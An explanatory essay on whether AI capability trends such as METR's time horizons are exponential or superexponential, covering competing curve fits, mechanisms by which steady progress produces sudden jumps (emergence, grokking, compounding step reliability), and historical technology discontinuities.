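*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, argues that forecasters should give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements no more than about 5% weight. Hilton thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, once AI substantially speeds up AI research, but that the existing measurements provide almost no information about when that will happen.

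His main reason is that the fast growth since 2024 probably has a temporary cause. The newest models in the data had all learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Developers began with little computing power for this step, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it uses about as much computing power as older kinds of training, it can grow only as fast as they do, and progress should return closer to its earlier pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicts the same slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A new technique could produce another burst, but we can't tell from the shape of the current one how often such techniques arrive.

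Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. If an AI works on tasks twice as long, it gets feedback on its success half as often, so training it should take about twice as much computing power. When computing power grows exponentially, the time horizon should too.

One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which he thought didn't distinguish much between exponential and superexponential growth. He based his case for superexponential growth on general skills such as planning and correcting one's own mistakes. He could not believe that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year ones would take as much extra computing power as going from one hour to ten. Hilton answered that combining the results of ten enormous projects may be a hard problem in itself. Nobody can test intuitions about million-year projects, and they are an unreliable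 guide to the earlier step from hours to months.

For practical forecasting, Hilton suggests fitting an exponential to a past period as long as the one being forecast, and using wide error bars. A five-year forecast, for example, would extend the trend of the past five years.

In a later post, Hilton raised a possible problem for his own argument. The AI researcher Noam Brown had noticed that the time human experts needed for the hardest mathematics problems AI could solve was growing about tenfold each year, from five seconds for school problems to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. At that rate, Brown expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in perhaps 2028, but by his account it happened much sooner.

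Hilton wrote that if a careful study confirmed this break in the trend, it would be substantial evidence against his argument. Such a study would be difficult because people hear about the open problems that AI has solved rather than all those it has attempted, and the solved ones may be easier for AI than for people.

### Four curves with equally good fits

Moss (2026) compared the curves more formally in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR first estimates each AI's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss estimated everything together using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. The method estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

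Moss fitted four curves to the rise in ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon; an accelerating curve; a power law that could bend either way; and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well, including on a measure of how well they would predict results left out of the fit.

The exponential and accelerating curves gave fairly close forecasts at first. The 50% horizon reached one month in September 2028 on the exponential and in November 2027 on the accelerating curve, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached even one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumptions, so they contained practically no information about when, or whether,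 a singularity would come.

These results come mainly from models covered by METR's newer task set. When Moss added older models, the trend had a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The shape of the trend before 2024 is some evidence against one unchanging exponential, though it doesn't establish how the trend will continue.

Moss also found that the choice of statistical model can greatly change the 80% horizon. METR had reported about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from those of the same length, because the unusually hard ones pull the success rate down. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model also averaged over easy and hard tasks, yet gave recent leading AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the results differed because Moss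 treated rough estimates of task length as actual timings. The difference shifts the whole trend line, but by Moss's calculation it changes most forecast dates by only about a year.

### The sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, another name for a logistic curve, to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025:

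h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid on earlier data and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, lay far in the future. In the new fit the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The inflection date makes it possible to estimate where the curve levels off, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes through that point, its value at the inflection was lower, so the ceiling must be below 4 hours 34 minutes. The curve may miss GPT-5 slightly, but its mean squared error over the 15 models was only 27 (in square minutes, to judge by the size of the errors), so it can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. Even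 a miss that large would put the ceiling no higher than about 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR's newer tasks give longer horizons, including 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, so a fair comparison requires raising that ceiling in proportion, to a little over 8 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Both exceed the raised ceiling, so the slowdown in the fitted curve did not happen.

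The sigmoid nevertheless had by far the smallest errors in the paper's comparison. The last column below shows what each curve was fitted to.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | Horizons |
| Product of two sigmoids | 204 | Success on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Product of flexible curves | 512 | Success on individual tasks |
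| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | Success on individual tasks |

The table lists each curve's squared error in the horizon itself, but only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. This measure also gives little weight to early models, because a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts as much as a 400% error on a 4-minute one. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which gives equal percentage errors the same weight.

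The last row shows how much the method of fitting matters. A product of two exponentials can get arbitrarily close to METR's single exponential if the second one contributes little enough. Its error could therefore have been about 340, but the reported error was over eight times that. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves.

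Their second model is more interesting, because it includes a cause. It splits an AI's capability into what it gains from basic training, b, and what it gains from training in reasoning, r:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r).

Basic training and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the reasoning term, r, counts only for reasoning models. The two terms are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. On this account, basic training slowed down just as reasoning took off, so the total continued to look exponential. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for basic training and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

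The paper proves a theorem about a simpler version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points,

f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − ka), with a at least 2.

Before x = 0, none of the technologies is near its ceiling, and f grows like e^(kx). After that, f is approximately exp(−(a/2)(k − x/a)²), and its growth rate falls steadily from k towards zero. Past the last inflection, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With three technologies, f doubles every 0.23 units at first, about every 0.35 once one of them has levelled off, and about every 0.69 once two have. Growth stops when the third levels off, unless someone invents a fourth.

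In this simplified product, the doubling time can only get longer, because each sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the start. In METR's data, however, doubling times get shorter after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this because of the 1 in 1 + γ₂r. While r is tiny, that factor stays near 1 and reasoning contributes almost nothing to growth. As r rises, reasoning's contribution first increases and then fades. The theorem therefore supports the idea that separate S-curves can combine into long exponential-looking growth, but it doesn't explain the speed-up.

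The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts for dates up to about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original score gives about 7 hours by then, or between 10 and 11 hours on the newer tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already exceeded those figures, so both forecasts were too low. The exponential with an 89-day doubling time did better. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, it gives about 19 hours for March 2026, which is compatible with Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours.

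Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their sigmoid shows that it was at least as fragile, but doesn't refute their point about exponentials. Their broader argument, that continued growth depends on new breakthroughs, remains open. Growth may have continued because another technique took over, or because reasoning was still far from its limit.

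### A change of pace around 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute, found a speed-up in a different measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after a break in the trend in April 2024. That was some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

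A comparison like this can mislead if the break date was chosen using the same data. A search for the best place to bend a noisy straight line will find one, and the slopes on either side will differ even if the underlying trend never changed. A fair test runs the same search on artificial data with no break and compares the size of the differences it finds. The alternative is to wait for new data. By September 2026, Epoch put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The faster pace had lasted well beyond the period covered by the original data, with no sign of a further increase.

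This looks more like one change of pace than continuous acceleration. But the index has no natural unit, and equal gains in points don't necessarily correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon. A commenter in the replies to Hilton suggests that the index could rise in a straight line while the time horizon grew faster than exponentially.

In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr of METR doubts that reinforcement learning explains most of the apparent kink in time horizons. Developers may instead be increasingly training AIs on tasks like METR's, because developers and METR both need tasks that a computer can score easily. Measured progress would then be real but narrower than it seems. METR's harder tasks may also suit AIs particularly well, for example by letting them check their score as often as they like. Or the kink may be luck, since about 20 effective data points are too few to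 reliably distinguish a break from noise. A similar break in Epoch's index makes luck less likely, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the same kind of training could have raised benchmark scores in general.

### When the tasks run out

METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the run of more capable models that should have helped to separate the curves. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best AIs could already do most of it. If an AI succeeds more than half the time on nearly all the tasks, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the length of the longest ones, so the estimate depends on a few failures and on the shape of the fitted curve. This is why METR warned about values above 16 hours.

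The small number of tasks was a problem even earlier. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. If the lengths of those tasks were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, solving one more would raise a model's horizon by about 10%.

The resulting errors are large compared with the differences between the curves. METR puts the typical error on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. If an exponential and AI 2027's superexponential start from the same horizon and doubling time, they are still identical after the superexponential's first doubling. After its fifth, the superexponential is only 1.9 times as high as the exponential, which is about the usual error on one model. Averaging over several models would help, but new models are often too similar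 to count as independent evidence.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis doesn't challenge the exponential trend. They point out that METR's method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't build exponential growth into the results. Their own models for estimating horizons predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 measures they tried. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

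Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. A straight line on METR's graph may therefore reflect steady growth in ability, and the conversion into hours may add distortions.

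That conversion could matter more for longer tasks. Where difficulty barely rises with length, as between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this couldn't happen again somewhere beyond a day. Steady progress in ability would then appear on METR's graph as superexponential growth. If difficulty instead rose unusually fast with length, the same progress would appear as a plateau. A bend in that range would be especially hard to interpret because the task lengths in METR's November 2026 update are estimates.

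## How can steady progress produce a sudden result?

Other measures besides the time horizon could also shoot up while the underlying progress stays steady. In many fields, something improves at an even pace, and most of the improvement seems to achieve nothing until a small further gain makes a large difference to the result people care about.

### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. When each step is 90% reliable, the job succeeds about 0.003% of the time, or once in 38,000 attempts. When each step is 99% reliable, the job succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

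The table follows a machine whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

When the error rate per step, ε, is small, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is close to e^(−nε). Success therefore becomes common once the expected number of mistakes per job, nε, falls to about one. Someone who tested only the long job would see the machine almost always fail in the first year and usually succeed by the fourth. Testing single steps or shorter jobs can reveal this mechanism, because the improvement shows up there years earlier.

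A Korean-language test of reasoning may be a real example. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 language models against the amount of computation used to train them. Scores stay near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then rise steeply. The researchers fitted a regression to the models' accuracy at each step, leaving out the five best performers, and it accurately predicted those five models' accuracy at every step except the last. In one part of the test, the last step was a simple division, a skill not limited to the largest models, so the researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. Five models are a small sample, but accuracy at the earlier steps improved steadily, as this explanation requires.

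Real steps are rarely independent, and the formula doesn't apply to a worker who notices and fixes mistakes. Differences between tasks also make the jump more gradual. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, an AI's 80% time horizon would be ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or 3.1, times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a factor of four to six, so success falls off more gradually with length than it would if the risk were constant.

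### Crossing a physical threshold

A nuclear pile is a stack of uranium and a material that slows neutrons down. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, so after n generations the neutron population is kⁿ times its original size. At k = 0.99 the population halves every 69 generations and dies out, while at k = 1.01 it doubles every 70 generations, and many generations pass each second. The builders may have raised k from 0.99 to 1.01, only about 2%, in small, equal steps.

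The neutron population in a pile below the threshold indicates how close the threshold is, provided that a source keeps supplying neutrons. If the source adds S neutrons per generation, the population settles at S/(1 − k), which is 10S at k = 0.9, 100S at k = 0.99 and 1,000S at k = 0.999. The reciprocal of the population, (1 − k)/S, falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero at the threshold, k = 1. An experimenter who plots this reciprocal while enlarging the pile can see roughly where the threshold lies before reaching it, as the physicists who built the first pile did in 1942.

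Epidemics have the same threshold, at one new infection per case. In general, a system responds more strongly to a small, constant push as it gets closer to such a threshold. For most technologies, though, nobody knows which quantity corresponds to k, so nobody can make the plot.

### The last part of a job

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps little if the rest stays slow. If a share f of a job runs s times faster, the whole job runs

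1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose machines take over another tenth of a job every year and do their part a thousand times faster than people. After five years the job goes twice as fast, and after nine years about ten times as fast. In the tenth year people drop out entirely and it goes a thousand times as fast. The last tenth brings a hundredfold gain, although it is no larger than the tenths before it.

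An observer can recognise this situation by looking at how long each step takes. After nine years, the tenth of the job that people still do takes up 99% of the total time. If fast machines sit idle most of the time because a few human steps are slow, a jump is possible, and the observer can list the steps that must be automated before it happens.

The example assumes that the last tenth is no harder to automate than the first. People usually automate the easy parts first, so the last part may hold out for decades. If machines instead take over half of what remains each year, the job's speed doubles annually until it approaches the machines' own speed, with no jump at all. (A job such as AI research is more complicated, because doing it faster also improves the machines.)

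### Overtaking from below

A graph of the best available performance leaves out any technology that is still behind. Suppose an old technology improves by 2% a year, and a new one starts at a hundredth of its performance but improves by 40% a year. The old technology stays ahead for 14 years, and the graph rises by 2% a year. The new one takes the lead in year 15, and from then on the graph rises by 40% a year. The gain in year 16 equals 17 years of progress at the old rate. If that gain arrives as a single new product, it counts as a discontinuity under the ten-year threshold, even though neither technology's rate of improvement changed.

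Cars overtook horses in roughly this way. Karl Benz's car of 1886 reached about 16 km/h, far slower than a galloping horse, and early cars were expensive and unreliable. Bad cars were on the roads long before good ones, so a forecaster who tracked cars could have seen the change coming, while one who only extended the record of horse breeding would have missed it.

That is a fair argument against expecting such surprises often, but it has two limits. First, few people invest in a technology while it is worse than its rival. Once it pulls ahead, it attracts money and engineers, so it may then improve faster than before. Second, some technologies have no poor early version, because they do nothing useful until someone has paid a large fixed cost.

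To predict that one technology will overtake another, a forecaster has to plot each rival separately, including those that are currently inferior. A logarithmic scale makes it easy to see where two exponential trends would cross. Choosing which inferior technologies to follow is much harder, since most never catch up.

### Combinatorial growth

Inventors often combine things that already exist. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever people could make next from what they already have. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) turns this idea into a model of the history of tools. About 2.6 million years ago, our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool. The number of kinds grew extremely slowly for a very long time, then shot up.

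Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the rule as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢC(M(t), i),

where M is the number of kinds of object, μ is the share of them that disappears at each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M. The factor αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield something new, and the sum runs from pairs up to all M objects at once. If α is the same for every size of combination, the sum comes to α(2^M − M − 1). When every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

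A small α produces a long flat stretch before the explosion. If one combination in ten thousand works, the explosion comes after about 7,800 steps. Going from two objects to three takes about 5,150 steps, from three to four about 1,550, and from four to five about 600. All the remaining growth happens in the last 500 steps. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can replace a part in any existing one. Each wait is therefore at most half as long as the one before. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a continuous version of the rule in which each extra object at the start halves the time to the singularity.

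Losses delay the explosion only if they almost exactly balance the gains. With two objects and α at 1%, the explosion takes 85 steps if nothing disappears. If 0.5% of objects disappear at each step, gains and losses cancel. If losses are just 0.02% below that rate, the explosion is still delayed only to step 686.

An observer could recognise the mechanism in this basic version from the shrinking waits, but Cortês and colleagues also describe a version that is much harder to recognise. People improve single objects, which makes the total grow by 1% per step, and only one combination in a million works. The total then follows an almost perfect exponential until about step 210, when it explodes with what they call "essentially no warning". Fifty steps before the explosion, combinations add only about 1% to the growth rate, and 15 steps before it they add about 12%. Counting the combinations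 separately would not help either, because the expected number of successful ones is still below one at that point, so the observer would already have to know α.

Critics of the model rightly point out that a modeller can put the explosion at almost any date by choosing α, because the length of the flat stretch is inversely proportional to α. Supporters have applied the equation to income per person, manufactured goods and patents, but matching the shape of those curves is weak evidence when the timing is adjustable. The equation also has no terms for inventors, costs or institutions, so it doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England.

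American patents show people combining existing technologies, but *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) finds that the possible combinations vastly outnumber those that became inventions. The number of possibilities may therefore matter less than people's ability to find the good ones, and that ability doesn't double with every new object. Old technologies also drop out of use. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) shows that if they age on a characteristic timescale, the number of inventions never becomes infinite, although its growth can look hyperbolic for a while.

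### The dispute over emergent abilities

Neural networks offer better evidence than the history of tools, because researchers can train them repeatedly and look inside them. A network is made of units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. As language models grow, their loss falls smoothly, but on some tasks they score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then they improve sharply.

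In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers instead call any ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

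In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps might be an artifact of the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found sharp jumps when a score counted only exact answers, but smooth and predictable improvement when it used the probability that the model gave to each piece of the answer. Under exact scoring, a long answer counts only if every step is right. Exact scoring can also create a jump when there is only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. If a wrong answer always remains slightly more likely, the model's accuracy is still zero.

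Someone who needs complete, correct answers may not care that the probabilities improved smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass/fail score but not on a finer one. But a smooth score would be very useful for forecasting, because a forecaster could extend its trend.

Later work found cases where improvement still began abruptly under finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a measure of squared error all began to improve only once the general loss had fallen below a certain level. The improvement after that point may have been gradual, but an observer who had seen only the earlier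 results would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

Language models also change abruptly early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much the text a model has already read improves its predictions. In every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a continuous unit of information) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion words or word fragments of training. At the same time, these models formed induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

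### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a result is due to size or luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that did badly. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

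Suppose a model's chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see some failures followed by some successes, and may report a threshold. With different random seeds, it could have found the threshold at a different size. The average success rate over many runs would have risen by a steady 20 points from each size to the next.

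Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created the groups. They add that, by Schaeffer's own count, 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with sharp jumps stayed emergent under finer scoring. They also found a real size threshold. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

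The team tested a real language model with about 500 million weights by resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the new training data, nearly all copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. How much luck affects jumps in the largest models remains uncertain, because learning a format is a modest ability and training those models 80 times would be too expensive.

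Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when models learn a task. They used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, and compared ten random starts at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run. It came earlier on average in larger models, and it never happened in some of the small ones.

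The cause was in the attention heads, which control how much each earlier word contributes to a prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first copy that could do a task and put them into the previous copy, which could not. This alone recovered most of the ability. In an artificial task with a hidden table of rules, the network's loss fell in sharp steps, each of which came from learning one row of the table.

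These results suggest how smooth loss curves can coexist with sudden gains in ability. If a large model learns thousands of small skills at scattered times, its average loss will fall smoothly even though it learns each skill suddenly. The average loss is then no help in predicting when the model will learn a particular skill.

### Progress hidden inside a network

A network can also improve for a long time before its accuracy on new examples changes. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The network sees a random string of, say, 50 ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and finding two of the right ones doesn't help predict the answer without the third. Most of the networks did no better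 than chance for a long time, then quickly reached perfect accuracy.

The evidence suggests that training progresses gradually toward the right positions rather than searching at random until it finds them. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually throughout the flat stretch. A random search would also sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of the million runs did. Making the networks wider helped less and less, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more guesses made in parallel.

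The team worked out why for an idealised network. It splits the digits into three groups, each containing one secret position, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. If every weight starts at 1, the weight w on each secret position follows dw/dt = w², which is hyperbolic growth, while the other weights stay at 1. For 300 digits in groups of 100, this gives roughly the following accuracies, with time as a share of the wait until w would become infinite.

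| Time elapsed | Weight on each secret position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 33 | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the important weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 points. In each group, the other 99 digits obscure the secret digit's effect until its weight reaches about ten, and the answer depends on all three groups at once. Accuracy reaches 51% only after about 70% of the time has passed.

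In a related effect called grokking, a network gets all its training examples right early on but can handle new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. A network trained on 30% of all possible sums soon got those right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could do the rest.

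The researchers examined the weights of a trained network and found that it converts numbers into rotations around a circle, then combines the rotations with trigonometric identities. It uses only five frequencies, or speeds of rotation. They then went back through the network's training with two new measures. The first was its loss when only those five frequencies were kept in its output. The second was its loss on the training examples when only those five were removed. Removing them barely raises the loss of a network that has memorised its examples, but greatly raises the loss of one that has learned to add.

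For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. From pass 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary losses on old and new examples stayed flat, but both of the new measures showed the addition method developing. The memorised answers disappeared between passes 9,400 and 14,000, because the training procedure keeps shrinking weights that the network doesn't need. The loss on new sums fell sharply only during this clean-up, after the network had learned how to add.

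This is strong evidence that a sudden result can follow from gradual progress, but the new measures did not forecast it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. During the first 9,000 passes, nobody would have known which five frequencies to look at. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no general way to predict when the change would come.

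The warning can also be very short. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). In runs of thousands of passes, Nanda's first measure began to improve only about 50 passes before the ordinary loss on new examples did.

Lin and Wang found an earlier change by briefly strengthening or weakening the pressure that shrinks the weights, then letting training continue. In one run, these brief changes had no consistent effect until about pass 5,000. After that, strengthening the pressure reliably made the network generalise sooner, and weakening it delayed generalisation, although accuracy on new examples stayed at chance for thousands more passes. The method shows that something had changed while accuracy was still flat, but it can't give a warning in time,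 because the experimenter must wait for the network to generalise to see the effect.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to ordinary AI models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that outside small mathematical tasks, researchers get grokking only by starting the network with greatly inflated weights. It adds that the effect often looks less striking when they plot loss instead of accuracy. Nanda's networks showed no delay when trained on enough data.

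### Process, measure or sampling?

A sudden rise on a graph may come from the process itself, from how people measure it, or from long gaps between measurements, and each possible cause needs a different test.

Measuring more often can show whether a sudden jump is only the result of gaps between measurements. Halving the interval roughly halves the largest change from one point to the next on a smooth curve, but leaves a true jump the same size. Late in training, the saved Pythia models are 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the leaps that Baherwani and colleagues found there take at most 0.7% of the run. In Nanda's main network, by contrast, the clean-up took 4,600 passes, about a third of all the training up to that point, so measuring the loss every hundred passes would have shown it falling over many readings.

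A sudden jump came from the scoring if it disappears when a pass/fail score is replaced with a probability, or when the steps of a task are scored separately. Even if the jump remains, there may be a smoother quantity that nobody has thought to measure, as in Nanda's network before the researchers analyzed its internal workings.

Researchers can test the process only by repeating or altering it. They can train the same model from many random starts to see whether the jump always comes at the same size, or transplant one component, as with the attention patterns, to see whether that component was the missing one. Historians of technology can't do either, so they can only look for causes, such as a missing part that someone supplied shortly before the jump.

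Secrecy and infrequent releases lengthen the gaps between the results that people outside the laboratory see. At the fastest rate METR estimated, a developer that released nothing for a year would then release a model with a time horizon 17 times as long as its last one. To check whether steady progress produced such a jump, an observer would need results for the unreleased versions, plotted by the date each was finished.

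Measured in years of earlier progress, secrecy alone produces only small jumps. A developer that works at the usual pace and stays silent for a year reveals one year of progress at once. To reach the ten-year threshold, it would have to hide ten years of ordinary work or advance at ten times the public rate during its silent year. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain a jump worth a century of progress, unless nobody had been measuring the technology.

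## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend, and could anyone have known?

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps ahead of trend, and Grace (2020) reports the results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and five more clearly put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier records were so sparse or erratic that departures from them were not very surprising.

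The table lists the ten large, clear jumps, with sizes from AI Impacts.

| Event | Year | Trend | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
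| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

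Some famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely used. The printing press and Whitney's cotton gin may have caused jumps, but the early data are too poor to tell.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The researchers measure a discontinuity by dividing the gain over the previous record by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracting the years that passed between the two records. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the discontinuity is zero.

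Estimating the earlier rate of progress takes judgement, because a researcher has to decide where the relevant trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. These choices can affect the estimate more than the data do.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, jumped 140 years ahead of their trend in 1987. The first one, found in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average gain of 0.41 K a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats this progress as linear. The 1987 record was 93 K, a gain of 58 K in one year that would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate.

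But one could also treat the record as having grown by 2.9% a year. At that rate, going from 35 K to 93 K would take only 35 years, and the discontinuity shrinks to 34 years. The table applies both baselines to all four jumps that AI Impacts found.

| Material | Year | Old record | New record | Linear baseline | Exponential baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbN | 1941 | 9.3 K (1930) | 16 K | 14 years | 2 years |
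| LaBaCuO₄ | 1986 | 23.2 K (1973) | 35 K | 26 years | 2 years |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | 35 K (1986) | 93 K | 140 years | 34 years |
| BiCaSrCu₂O₉ | 1987 | 93 K (1987) | 105 K | 10 years | 3 years |

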